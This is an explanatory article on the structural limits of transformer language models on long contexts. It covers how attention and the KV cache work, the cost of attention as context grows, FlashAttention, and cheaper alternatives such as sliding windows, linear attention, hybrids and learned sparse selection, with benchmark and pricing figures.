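# Structural limits of transformer language models on long contexts: the main criticisms and the evidence

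## How a transformer produces text, and the four criticisms of its design

A large language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Nearly all the leading models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. Critics have argued for years that some faults of these models come from the design, so more data and computing power would not remove them. Researchers test this claim mainly on long inputs, such as a whole book or a large body of program code, because most of the alleged faults should get worse as the input grows.

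Judging that argument takes a working picture of what a transformer computes. The fragment "The cat sat" is long enough to supply one.

### From text to the next token

The first step is to split the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a word, part of a word or a symbol. In the example used here, "The", "cat" and "sat" are one token each. Vaswani and colleagues used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for their English–German system. The model then replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding, which had 512 numbers in the original design. These numbers are learned in training, when a computer adjusts the network's parameters, or weights, until the network gives high probability to the token that actually comes next in a vast body of text.

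Embeddings alone don't encode word order. The next operation, attention, takes a weighted average over tokens, and the order of the terms doesn't change an average. The model therefore also needs a signal for position. Vaswani and colleagues added to each embedding a vector built from sine and cosine waves of different frequencies. They found that learned position vectors worked almost equally well, but kept the waves in the hope that these would also work on sequences longer than any in training.

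Attention is the step that lets one token's vector draw on the others. The model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and gets three new vectors. The query serves to score the tokens up to and including the current one. The key is what a query scores against. The value is what a token contributes to the average once the scores are in. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

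$$\mathrm{Att}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where d is the length of a query or key. The product QKᵀ is a table of dot products, one for each pair of tokens: multiply the matching entries of a query and a key, and add up the results. Softmax turns each row of the table into positive weights that sum to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the row's total. The division by √d keeps the scores in a usable range. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push softmax into a region where training signals almost vanish.

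In a small example with made-up numbers, d = 4, so √d = 2, and the query for "sat" is (2, 0, 1, 0). The values have only two entries to keep the sums short.

| Token | Key | Dot product with the query | Divided by 2 | Weight after softmax | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (10, 0) |
| cat | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (0, 10) |
| sat | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (10, 10) |

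The weights are e⁰ = 1, e² ≈ 7.39 and e¹ ≈ 2.72, each divided by their sum, 11.11. The output for "sat" is 0.09 × (10, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 10) + 0.24 × (10, 10), or about (3.3, 9.1). Most of it comes from "cat". In this way, a verb's vector can gain information about its subject.

A text generator must not use later tokens, because they have not been generated yet. The model sets their scores to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. In "The cat sat", this leaves one score for "The", two for "cat" and three for "sat", six in all. For n tokens the count is n(n+1)/2, so doubling a long text roughly quadruples the work.

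Statisticians had a version of this operation long before 2017. Shalizi (2023), in *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, identifies attention as kernel smoothing, a method that Nadaraya and Watson each published in 1964. Kernel smoothing estimates an unknown value by averaging the known ones, with more weight on the cases that most resemble the new one. Shalizi also objects to the name "attention", because human attention is selective, whereas this average gives at least some weight to every available vector.

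A real model runs several attention operations side by side, each with its own matrices, and combines their outputs. The original had eight of these "heads". The result passes to a feed-forward network, which handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that expands it from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative numbers to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix that shrinks it back to 512. The model adds the input of each step, attention and feed-forward, back to its output, so the step adjusts the vector instead of replacing it. Together the two steps make up a layer. Vaswani and colleagues stacked six layers in each half of their translation system, one half for the source sentence and one for its translation. Today's text generators usually keep only the second half and have many more layers. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, has 80.

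After the last layer, the model converts the final vector for "sat" into one score per vocabulary entry, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A sampling rule then picks a token. In Shalizi's notation, the chance of token s is proportional to exp(βz), where z is its score and β is a setting that the user or developer chooses. Suppose "on" scores 2, "down" scores 1, "quietly" scores 0, and every other token scores far lower. With β = 1, the chances are about 67%, 24% and 9%. With β = 2, "on" rises to 87%, and with β = 0, every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. If the rule picks "on", the program adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on "The cat sat on".

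### What stays fixed and what grows

Generating text does not change the model's weights. The embedding table, the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, and the feed-forward matrices are the same for the first token of a conversation as for the last. The context does change. It consists of all the tokens the model can use for its next prediction, and the context window is the maximum number of tokens it can contain.

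A transformer doesn't need to recompute everything for each new token, because earlier tokens can't draw on later ones. The keys and values for "cat" stay the same when "on" arrives, so serving software stores them in a KV cache (K for key, V for value). The model then computes a query, key and value only for "on", and scores that query against four keys in each head. *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving* (2026) reports that the cache reduces the work for one new token from the order of N² to the order of N, for a context of N tokens.

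A transformer therefore handles a request in two phases, which Li, Wang and Chen (2026) describe in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. In decode, it produces the output one token at a time, and at each step it reads the entire cache and appends one entry per layer. Prefill is limited mostly by how fast the processor can do arithmetic. Decode does little arithmetic per step and is often limited by how fast the hardware can fetch the cache from memory. *Moment-KV* (2026) explains that a prompt of M tokens followed by T generated tokens leaves M + T entries, so the cache grows linearly with the length of the text.

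The cache is a record of the earlier tokens in the context, and the model only adds to it. Older recurrent networks instead carried a state of fixed size and rewrote it at every token as sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ), where sₜ₋₁ is the old state and xₜ is the new input. A recurrent network therefore has to select what to keep as it reads each token, while a transformer keeps everything in its context and selects from it when a later query needs it.

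### Kiruluta's list

In January 2026 Kiruluta, in *Spectral Generative Flow Models* (2026), collected the main complaints about this design in one place, as the case for a replacement that would generate text through continuous dynamics. The list has four main entries:

- Quadratic scaling: attention computes an interaction between every pair of tokens, so time and memory grow with the square of the length. Approximations reduce the bill but keep the same all-to-all mechanism.
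- Discreteness: cutting text into tokens from a finite vocabulary destroys continuity and geometric structure. The model has to recover them indirectly, from embeddings and statistics.
- Weak inductive bias: an inductive bias is an assumption built into an architecture that favours some solutions before any data is seen, and transformers have few. They must learn coherence from enormous datasets, and Kiruluta blames this for invented facts and for poor performance on contexts longer than those in training.
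- Static parameterization: fixed weights produce every token, and no internal state evolves over time. The model also settles its uncertainty at each step by committing to one token.

Kiruluta adds that transformers transfer badly between text, images and sound, and that attention only approximates something more basic, but returns to these four criticisms when summarizing the argument.

Each criticism had earlier or separate advocates. The one about computation is as old as the transformer. Vaswani and colleagues calculated that the work in an attention layer grows as n²·d, for n tokens and vectors of length d, and noted that attention is faster than a recurrent layer when n is smaller than d. That was safe to assume for single sentences and vectors of 512 numbers, but n far exceeds d in a context of 100,000 tokens. The paper also suggested reducing the work by letting each token attend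 only to a neighbourhood of r tokens. Understanding AI's *Why large language models struggle with long contexts* later presented the criticism to general readers, and argued that scaling up transformers would not by itself yield models that can handle billions of tokens.

Shalizi raised versions of the other three criticisms, with more doubt about what follows from them. Shalizi considers tokens more arbitrary than morphemes, the smallest meaningful units that linguists recognise. This objection is milder than Kiruluta's, since a better vocabulary would answer it and would still be discrete. To illustrate the criticisms about data and state, Shalizi uses the even process, a toy source of 0s and 1s in which 1s always come in unbroken runs of even length. Predicting it takes one bit of memory, to record whether the current run has been odd or even so far. A model with a maximum context length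 and no lasting state has no place to store that bit. It can only learn longer and longer contexts as separate cases, which uses up data on an almost trivial pattern. Shalizi admits to having no idea what this means in practice.

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) came to the problem of missing state through the study of human thought. Their paper, *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, is about state tracking, which means keeping an up-to-date summary of a situation that changes step by step. In one of their tests, a model has to think of a number between 1 and 100 and answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". Gemini 3 (Fast) answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70, which no number satisfies.

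### Costs, impossibilities and observed weaknesses

These criticisms are hard to weigh against each other because they are different types of claims. Some are about the resources a model needs. For a model like Llama 3.1 70B, Li and colleagues estimate that the KV cache for a single request of 128,000 tokens takes up roughly 40 GiB, half the memory of an Nvidia H100 processor. This makes long contexts expensive and limits how many users one machine can serve, but it does not make any answer wrong, and money or better engineering can reduce the problem.

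A proven impossibility is a theorem that no setting of the weights can do a certain job, however long the model is trained. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) bases its argument on one such theorem, by Merrill and Sabharwal (2023). The theorem places whatever a transformer computes in a single pass within TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and moderate size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. Intuitively, the number of layers stays the same however long the input gets, which limits how many steps can follow one another. The hardest kinds of state tracking, such as following the ball in a shell game, appear to lie outside TC⁰.

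The conditions of such a theorem matter as much as its conclusion. This one covers a fixed number of layers, limited numerical precision and one pass through the network, so it does not bind a model that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back. The shell-game result also needs a conjecture, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, as *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) makes explicit. (NC¹ is a class of circuits whose depth may grow slowly with the input.)

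In 2023 Alman and Song proved that, in certain settings, no truly subquadratic algorithm, meaning one that runs in time n^(2−q) for some constant q above 0, can approximate attention to very high accuracy. Their proof, as *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (2026) explains, assumes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow any algorithm for a family of logic problems must be. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted that hypothesis and its weaker form, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) separately refuted the weaker form, which also disproves the strong one. Alman and Song's theorem remains true, but it no longer rules anything out because its premise is false. The refutations did not make attention any faster. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input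 that would fit in a computer's memory.

An observed weakness is a failure that researchers find in trained models, and its cause is unknown until someone isolates it. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) presents both a theorem and an observation about parity, the odd-or-even question from Shalizi's toy source. Hahn proved in 2020 that self-attention cannot compute parity at arbitrary length, under assumptions about how smoothly the model's output varies and how large its internal numbers can get. In the same year, Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers on parity and found that they failed on sequences longer than those in training. The experiment fits the theorem but does not depend on it, because a model may fail at a length where a solution exists if training did not find that solution. Connecting worst-case proofs with the behaviour of trained models is still a central challenge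 for the field, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

Evidence of weaknesses also goes out of date as models improve. Mozer and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a story in which Fred takes the day off, gets out a fishing pole and drives to the bank. The model first advised on footwear for a river bank. When asked about cash machines, it then answered as if Fred had gone to a financial institution, without acknowledging the change. The researchers take this as evidence of a fundamental limitation in the architecture, but they also report that newer, more powerful models are much less prone to the error. If those newer models are still transformers, the architecture cannot be the whole explanation.

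## What attention costs as the context grows

Kiruluta's first criticism is that attention needs time and memory proportional to N² for a context of N tokens. The time claim holds for reading a long input with full attention, although the N² term stays small until the input reaches tens of thousands of tokens. The memory claim describes an implementation that became outdated in 2022. A long context does need memory for the KV cache, which grows only in proportion to N but is often the bigger problem in practice.

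### How much of the arithmetic is attention

In a popular account of this growth, Understanding AI counts the comparisons attention makes in GPT-3. The model has 96 layers of 96 heads, so it makes 9,216 comparisons for each pair of tokens. A prompt of 10 tokens contains 45 pairs and needs 414,720 comparisons, while one of 10,000 tokens needs 460 billion. The count is right, but it leaves out the rest of the model's computation, so it can't show how long a prompt must be before attention becomes a significant share of the total.

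A fuller count includes the model's width, d, the length of each token's vector. In one layer, scoring one token against another takes about d multiplications, summed over all heads, and weighting the other token's value takes about d more. Attention therefore takes about 2td multiplications for a token that can draw on t tokens. In prefill, t rises from 1 to N and averages about N/2, so the average token takes about Nd multiplications.

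The rest of the layer takes the same number of multiplications per token at any length. Producing the query, key and value and combining the heads' outputs takes four multiplications by a d × d matrix, or 4d². A feed-forward layer four times as wide as the vector adds 4d² to expand it and 4d² to shrink it again. The total is 12d², which equals the length-dependent Nd when N = 12d. For a model of width 4,096, that is 49,152 tokens. In such a model, the length-dependent part accounts for 2% of the multiplications at 1,000 tokens, 17% at 10,000, 67% at 100,000 and 95% at a million. Doubling a short prompt therefore roughly doubles the work, and the increase comes close to fourfold only well past 50,000 tokens.

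A generated token comes at the end of the context and attends to all N tokens, so its attention takes the full 2Nd operations. In decode, attention therefore takes more operations than everything else combined once N exceeds 6d, or about 24,600 tokens in the same model. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) gives an exact formula for the number of operations in a decode step. For Llama 3 70B, whose width is 8,192, the formula gives a crossover near 53,000 tokens, close to the 49,152 given by N = 6d.

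Many current models use grouped key-value heads, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. This shrinks the matrices that produce keys and values, but every query head still scores every token. With eight query heads to a group, 12d² falls to 10.25d², so the prefill crossover in the example drops only from about 49,000 to 42,000 tokens.

Mixture-of-experts layers greatly reduce the computation outside attention, so attention dominates at much shorter contexts. They replace the feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and send each token through only a few. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company MiniMax, gives a total of 229.9 billion parameters, of which each token uses 9.8 billion. The model has 62 layers, and its 48 query heads have a combined width of 6,144. In prefill, attention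 scores therefore take an average of 62 × 6,144 × N multiplications per token for a context of N tokens. This equals the 9.8 billion multiplications for everything else at about 26,000 tokens. If every token used all the parameters, the two would be equal at about 600,000 tokens. At the model's limit of about 197,000 tokens, attention takes more than seven times as many multiplications as everything else. MiniMax nevertheless went back to full attention in every layer for the M2 series, after mixing two kinds of attention in an earlier model.

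### Attention without the N × N table

Softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials in its row, which seems to require the complete row before the averaging can begin. Standard code therefore wrote the whole N × N table of scores to the processor's main memory and read it back. At 100,000 tokens and two bytes per score, the table would take 20 GB for one head in one layer.

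*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) showed that a program can compute attention from running totals, without keeping every score. In the earlier example, the scaled scores of the "sat" query for "The", "cat" and "sat" were 0, 2 and 1. If the program takes the first two tokens as one block, it adds up their exponentials, 1 + 7.39 = 8.39, and their values multiplied by those exponentials, 1 × (10, 0) + 7.39 × (0, 10) = (10, 73.9). It can then discard both scores. Adding the next block, "sat" alone, brings the totals to 11.11 and (37.2, 101.1). Dividing the second total by the first gives (3.3, 9.1), the same output as before. The real algorithm also keeps the largest score so far, which stops the exponentials from growing too large for the hardware.

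Each query needs only these few numbers, however long its row is, so the extra memory grows with N. The result is exact, and Dao and colleagues proved that the arithmetic stays proportional to N²d. The method is faster because it keeps each block in the small on-chip memory, which on the Nvidia A100 is about ten times as fast as main memory. In a training step for GPT-2 medium with 1,024 tokens, it did 75.2 billion operations, against 66.6 billion for the standard method, because it recomputed scores that it had thrown away. But it moved 4.4 GB to and from main memory instead of 40.3 GB, and took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. In tests up to 64,000 tokens, its memory use grew linearly with length and was up to 20 times lower than that of other exact methods, but its running time still grew with the square of the length.

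So the N² growth in memory came from the software. FlashAttention did not remove the N² from the time or from the traffic between main memory and chip, as *Not All Attention Is Equal* points out, but it made the constant in front much smaller.

### How large the KV cache gets

No reordering of the arithmetic removes the need for the KV cache, which holds a key and a value per token for every key-value head in every layer. Its size in bytes is

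$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head length} \times \text{bytes per number} \times N$$

MiniMax M2.7, a 2026 model in the M2 series, is a good example because it uses full attention throughout. SemiAnalysis, an AI hardware research firm, lists 62 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head length of 128, which match the model's configuration file on Hugging Face. At the usual two bytes per number, each token adds 2 × 62 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 253,952 bytes to the key-value cache. A context of 100,000 tokens takes up about 25 GB, nearly a third of the 80 GB on an Nvidia H100. At a million tokens, about five times the model's limit, the cache would need 254 GB, more than the roughly 230 GB that the model's weights take up at one byte each.

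Other designs store fewer bytes per token. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, compresses each layer's keys and values into one vector of 512 numbers plus 64 that encode position. SemiAnalysis lists 78 layers for the model, which makes 89,856 bytes per token, not counting the small index that the model uses to pick tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model that uses 890 bytes per token. It merges the entries of neighbouring tokens, shares them between layers and stores each number in four bits. It also keeps a fixed-size, detailed cache of the most recent tokens.

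| Model | Bytes per token | Cache at 100,000 tokens | Cache at 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 327,680 | 33 GB | 328 GB |
| MiniMax M2.7 (2026) | 253,952 | 25 GB | 254 GB |
| GLM-5.2 (2026) | 89,856 | 9 GB | 90 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | 890 | 0.09 GB | 0.9 GB |

The cache grows in proportion to N in every row, but the constant differs by a factor of more than 350 between the first row and the last, so engineering can greatly reduce the cache's size. Whether such compression makes a model worse is a separate question, best discussed with the methods that score fewer pairs.

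### How much slower long contexts are

A larger cache slows generation as well as taking up more storage, because the processor must fetch the whole cache for every new token. Singh calculates that an H100 can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from main memory. Attention does only one operation per byte it reads from the cache, or eight if eight query heads share each key and value, so the arithmetic units spend most of decode waiting for data.

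Serving software normally limits this problem by handling many requests together, so that they share one pass over the weights. Requests can't share their caches unless they begin with the same text. Singh calculates that for a single request to Llama 3 70B, the cache accounts for more traffic than the weights only above 427,000 tokens. That threshold drops to 13,400 tokens per request with 32 requests at once, and to 1,700 with 256. *CoMem* (2026) reports measurements that show the same pattern. With 16 requests at a time, the time per token barely depended on context length below about 8,000 tokens, but with 64 it rose in proportion to length from the start.

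Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, measured current open-weight models in two settings. On a DGX Spark, an Nvidia desktop machine, they ran one request at a time. For several models, the delay between tokens roughly doubled from the shortest contexts to the longest, and memory use also rose. On H100 servers, they ran three models with many requests of random length up to a set limit. They had processed the input beforehand, so these results cover only decode. Lowering the limit from 256,000 tokens to 16,000 let the same hardware produce 3.6 times as many tokens per second with GLM 5.2, 5.6 times as many with Kimi K2.6 and 7 times as many with Qwen 3 Coder Next. At a fixed rental price for the processors, the cost per generated token falls by the same factors.

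Raising the limit 16-fold thus slowed the models by much less than a factor of 16, because part of the work for each token doesn't depend on the context. Surprisingly, Qwen slowed down most, even though three quarters of its layers use a form of linear attention whose compute per token doesn't grow with length. A likely reason is that only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters are active for each token. With so little fixed work, the growing compute in the remaining quarter of its layers noticeably reduces speed even at shorter contexts.

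DeepSeek reports much slower growth in computation for V4.1-Flash, which scores only a selection of the stored entries. The arithmetic needed to generate one token rises by a quarter as the context grows from 4,000 to a million tokens.

### Context windows and what providers charge

Context windows have grown despite these costs. ChatGPT had a window of 8,192 tokens when it came out in 2022, according to Understanding AI. Among the models that Belcak and colleagues list, Claude Opus 4.5 accepts 200,000 tokens, Kimi K2.6 accepts 256,000, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.2 accept a million. GPT 5.6 Sol accepts 1.05 million, enough for *War and Peace* (about 753,000 tokens). Claude Opus 5 accepts up to a million, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. All of these windows are smaller than the 2 million tokens that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted in 2024.

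Google charged twice as much per token for that model once the context passed 128,000 tokens, and Understanding AI thought this probably reflected the growing cost of attention. In 2025, Anthropic similarly charged a higher rate for an entire request, including the first 200,000 tokens, if the input exceeded 200,000 tokens, according to its pricing documentation. Surcharges have since become less uniform. EvoLink, a company that resells access to models, reports from Anthropic's terms that Claude Fable 5 has the same price per token for a request of 900,000 tokens as for one of 9,000. GPT 5.6 Sol's standard price still applies only up to 272,000 tokens, about a quarter of what the model accepts.

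Prices are weak evidence for or against a high cost of processing long inputs. A provider can charge one rate and use revenue from short requests to cover the cost of long ones, and Belcak and colleagues point out that flat retail prices hide the differences they measured. Anthropic has not published the architecture of its models, so a flat rate may mean that long inputs have become cheap to process or only that few customers send them.

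### Agents and prompt caching

Much of the demand for long contexts now comes from agents, which are models that work in a loop. The model writes a command, a program runs it and adds the result to the context, and the model writes the next command. Each step sends the whole history again. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, a run of 100 steps sends 5.05 million input tokens. Only 100,000 of them are new, so reprocessing the full history at every step would waste most of the computation.

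Prompt caching avoids most of the waste. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if a new prompt begins with the same 50,000 tokens as an old one, the server can load the stored entries for those tokens and run prefill only on the rest. The match has to start at the first token, so if one word near the beginning changes, every later entry has to be recomputed. *EfficientAgent* (2026) reports that prompt caching made coding agent runs up to 11.1 times faster.

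Providers pass on part of the saving:

| Model | New input, per million tokens | Cached input, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $5 | $0.50 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | $4 | $0.40 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | $0.30 | $0.06 |

The MiniMax prices come from Pi's *MiniMax-M2.7*, a page of model specifications. At Fable 5's rates, the input for the 100-step run would cost $50.50 without caching. With caching it would cost $6.20, including a surcharge of $2.50 per million tokens for storing new ones. Rereading old tokens accounts for $4.95 of that, and this part of the bill grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, even though cached tokens are charged at a tenth of the usual input price. A 200-step run would cost $22.40.

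Belcak and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 work on 500 issues reported in popular software projects. The model processed 20 million new input tokens and 420 million cached ones, and wrote 4.4 million. This cost $420 at list prices, half of it for cached input. *TripleKV* (2026) reports that a large enough cache can supply between 84.6% and 99.5% of agents' input tokens.

With so little left for prefill, decode takes up most of the time in an agent's run, and fetching the cache takes up most of decode. *CoMem* found this on coding tasks, and *Observation, Not Prediction* (2026) found that agents' long contexts use up the memory bandwidth. In *AgentPerfBench* (2026), storage ran out as well, because the caches of 40 coding agents running at once no longer fitted into the 80 GB of an H100. Throughput fell by 43–76% between 200 and 320 agents, while throughput for ordinary chat kept rising.

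This holds only while the cache survives. An agent may wait seconds or minutes for a program to finish, while the server needs the space for other users. If the server discards the agent's cache, the next step starts with a full prefill, and the N² arithmetic applies again. Servers can instead move the cache to the computer's ordinary memory, but the connection is about 50 times slower than an H100's own memory, by Singh's figures, so fetching M2.7's 25 GB would take about 0.4 seconds. *EfficientAgent* found that moving the cache made the same coding workload faster on one type of Nvidia processor, slower on another and no different on a third. Better predictions of which agent will return next help more reliably. *CacheWise* (2026) combined these predictions with priority for requests whose cache was still in place, and finished coding sessions up to about 3.5 times faster.

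DeepSeek's engineers treat prefill, the stage when the model processes its input, as a serious computational burden, and they designed V4.1-Flash to use 8 billion parameters per token during prefill and 16 billion during generation. They also report that reducing the compute needed for attention has made storing and moving the key-value cache a more prominent bottleneck.

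## Ways to make attention cheaper, and what they give up

Methods that reduce the computation in attention either leave most earlier tokens out of the weighted average or blend them into a summary. The main designs differ in when they determine what to leave out. In a sliding window, this is fixed in advance by position. In linear attention and state-space models, it happens as each token arrives and is merged into a store of fixed size. In learned selection, it happens only when a query arrives, through a search for the tokens that matter to that query. Choosing later usually preserves more accuracy, but the search also takes computation, which in most current models still grows with the square of the context length.

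### Sliding windows with sink tokens

In sliding-window attention, each token attends only to the w most recent tokens. Reading N tokens then takes about N × w comparisons per head instead of N²/2. With w = 512 and N = 100,000, that is 51 million comparisons instead of 5 billion. The KV cache also stops growing once it holds w entries. At MiniMax M2.7's 253,952 bytes per token, it would take up 0.13 GB instead of 25 GB.

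Early versions of sliding-window attention broke down as soon as the first tokens of the text left the window. Trained models put a large share of their attention on those tokens, regardless of their meaning. This happens because softmax weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. In 2024, Xiao and colleagues named these tokens attention sinks and found that keeping the first four tokens permanently, while sliding the window over the rest, prevents the breakdown.

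The model can no longer attend directly to tokens between the sinks and the window. Stacking layers can in principle recover some of that information, because a token can pass on what it gathered in the layer below, so l layers with a window of w tokens could reach back l × w tokens. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a needle test, which hides a fact in filler text and asks the model for it. At 4,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B with full attention found the fact almost every time. With a window of 512 tokens, including four sinks, it found the fact 19–23% of the time, depending on the version of the test. A fact at a random position would lie inside the window about one time in eight, so relaying information through the layers added little.

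### Linear attention and state-space models

Linear attention keeps a trace of every token. In ordinary attention the exponential ties each query to each key, so the scores computed for one query are useless for the next. Linear attention replaces the exponential with a product φ(q)·φ(k), where φ turns a vector into a list of m numbers, called features. The query then factors out of both sums:

$$\frac{\sum_{i\le t}\left(\phi(q_t)\cdot\phi(k_i)\right)v_i}{\sum_{i\le t}\phi(q_t)\cdot\phi(k_i)}=\frac{\phi(q_t)\,S_t}{\phi(q_t)\cdot z_t}$$

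$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\phi(k_t)^{\top}v_t,\qquad z_t=z_{t-1}+\phi(k_t)$$

S is a table with m rows and one column for each entry of a value vector, and z is a list of m numbers. Each new token adds to the numbers in S and z, but their dimensions stay the same.

Suppose the keys for the three values from "The cat sat" have the features (1, 0) for "The", (0, 1) for "cat" and (1, 1) for "sat". The sums are then S = [(20, 10), (10, 20)] and z = (2, 2). A query with features (0, 1) selects the second row of S and divides it by the second entry of z, which gives (5, 10). That is the average of the values for "cat" and "sat", the same result as scoring the three tokens one by one. But no query can recover the value of "cat" alone, (0, 10), because the sums mix it with the value of "sat". With m features, the store can keep at most m keys fully separate, and a long text has far more than m keys.

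Linear attention takes on the order of m × d multiplications per token at any length, or N × m × d for the whole text. A state-space model, such as Mamba (2023), is similar but multiplies the old store by a gate before adding the new token: Sₜ = gₜSₜ₋₁ + new term. Many recent forms of linear attention also have such gates. With gates, an early token's contribution shrinks at every step. If the gates average 0.999, about 0.005% of it is left after 10,000 tokens. Gates keep old tokens from building up in the store, but the model has to fade tokens out before later queries determine which ones it needs.

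Much of the evidence on linear attention comes from retrofitting, in which researchers replace the attention in a trained transformer and then train the model a little further. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues compared 12 such conversions with plain sliding windows, which need no extra training, using base models with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters. On six question-answering benchmarks, a window of only 64 tokens kept 99.0% of the original score on average. The best conversion kept 99.1%, and the others kept between 74% and 98.6%. These scores reflect the benchmarks as much as the methods, since a test that a model can pass while reading 64 tokens at a time hardly measures the use of context. The row for QwQ-32B also looks like a mistake, because its window scores equal the full-attention scores to the decimal on all six benchmarks.

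Harder tests separated the methods more clearly. In GSM8K, the model writes out solutions to school mathematics problems. RULER is a set of synthetic tasks, such as finding hidden facts, tracing variables and counting words in long texts. The comparison used four kinds of RULER task. The scores below are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Attention | GSM8K | RULER tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 75.6% | 98.6% |
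| Window of 64 tokens | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Window of 512 tokens | 41.7% | 22.7% |
| Best linear conversion (QRWKV7) | 29.6% | 10.9% |

The 512-token window had the best average among the methods that use less compute than full attention on every base model, though not on every test. On the reading benchmark LongBench, for example, a linear conversion of Qwen2.5-32B scored 27.3, compared with 17.4 for the window and 37.9 for full attention. All the methods with fixed memory remained far behind full attention on long inputs.

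The result also applies only to retrofitted models. A transformer trained with full attention has learned keys and values suited to a cache that discards nothing. A window leaves those unchanged, while a conversion has to relearn them with little training. *MiniMax-01* (2025) reports the opposite result for models designed around layers that need less compute. In tests on models with one billion parameters, MiniMax kept full attention in every eighth layer and used either linear attention or windows of up to 1,024 tokens in the rest. The linear version did better on every measure, with the largest gap on the needle test.

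### Hybrids that keep some full attention

If a share f of the layers uses full attention, the N² term shrinks to f times its former size. In the earlier example of a model 4,096 numbers wide, attention began to take more computation than the rest of prefill at about 49,000 tokens. With full attention in one layer out of eight, and the other layers needing no more computation than before, that point moves to about 390,000 tokens. Hybrids therefore raise the length at which attention dominates, but its computation still grows quadratically.

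In models that keep only a few full-attention layers, those layers do most of the long-range retrieval. In *Latent Sparse Attention*, Kubicek, Caciolai and colleagues (2026) trained small 24-layer models in which every fourth layer used attention and the rest used a gated form of linear attention. The model with full attention in those six layers scored 34.7 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, while the one with sliding windows of 2,560 tokens scored 3.0. The linear layers were the same in both and could not make up the difference. The two models scored 45.6 and 45.2 on HellaSwag, a short commonsense benchmark, so the loss would not have shown up in an ordinary evaluation.

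How much the linear layers contribute depends on training. *Short window attention enables long-term memorization* (2025) reports that hybrids with shorter windows do better on retrieval in texts longer than those in training, probably because a short window forces the linear layers to carry information that a long one would supply. The paper therefore varies the window size at random during training. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) reports that its hybrids coped better with unfamiliar lengths when their linear layers covered only about the last 4,096 tokens and the full-attention layers, which had no position signal, handled the rest.

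### Learned selection, and why it can still be quadratic

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a different approach, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, in which every token stays in the cache and each query picks the ones it will use. A small network called an indexer does the picking. It gives each earlier token s a short key k, and gives the current token t a few short queries q with weights w, one pair for each of its heads. The score is

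$$I_{t,s}=\sum_{j} w_{t,j}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(q_{t,j}\cdot k_s\right)$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The model takes the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and runs ordinary attention on those alone. According to *IndexCache* (2026), training has two stages. In the first, the rest of the model stays frozen while the indexer learns to imitate the weights that full attention would assign. In the second, the whole model trains with selection switched on.

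A token that the indexer misses contributes nothing to that query, but later queries can still use it, and different queries need different tokens. Lufkin, Dawes and colleagues (2026), in *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer*, studied passages of about 260,000 tokens from fiction books. Each query put most of its weight on a small part of the text, but over many queries these parts together covered nearly all of it. Permanently discarding seldom-used tokens would therefore hurt some later query. Good selection for each query, however, loses little accuracy. 机器之心's *千万token下，比DeepSeek式稀疏注意力再快22倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kubicek and colleagues' work, notes that Qwen3.8-27B kept 98% of its RULER accuracy at 128,000 tokens when each query used only its 512 truly most relevant tokens.

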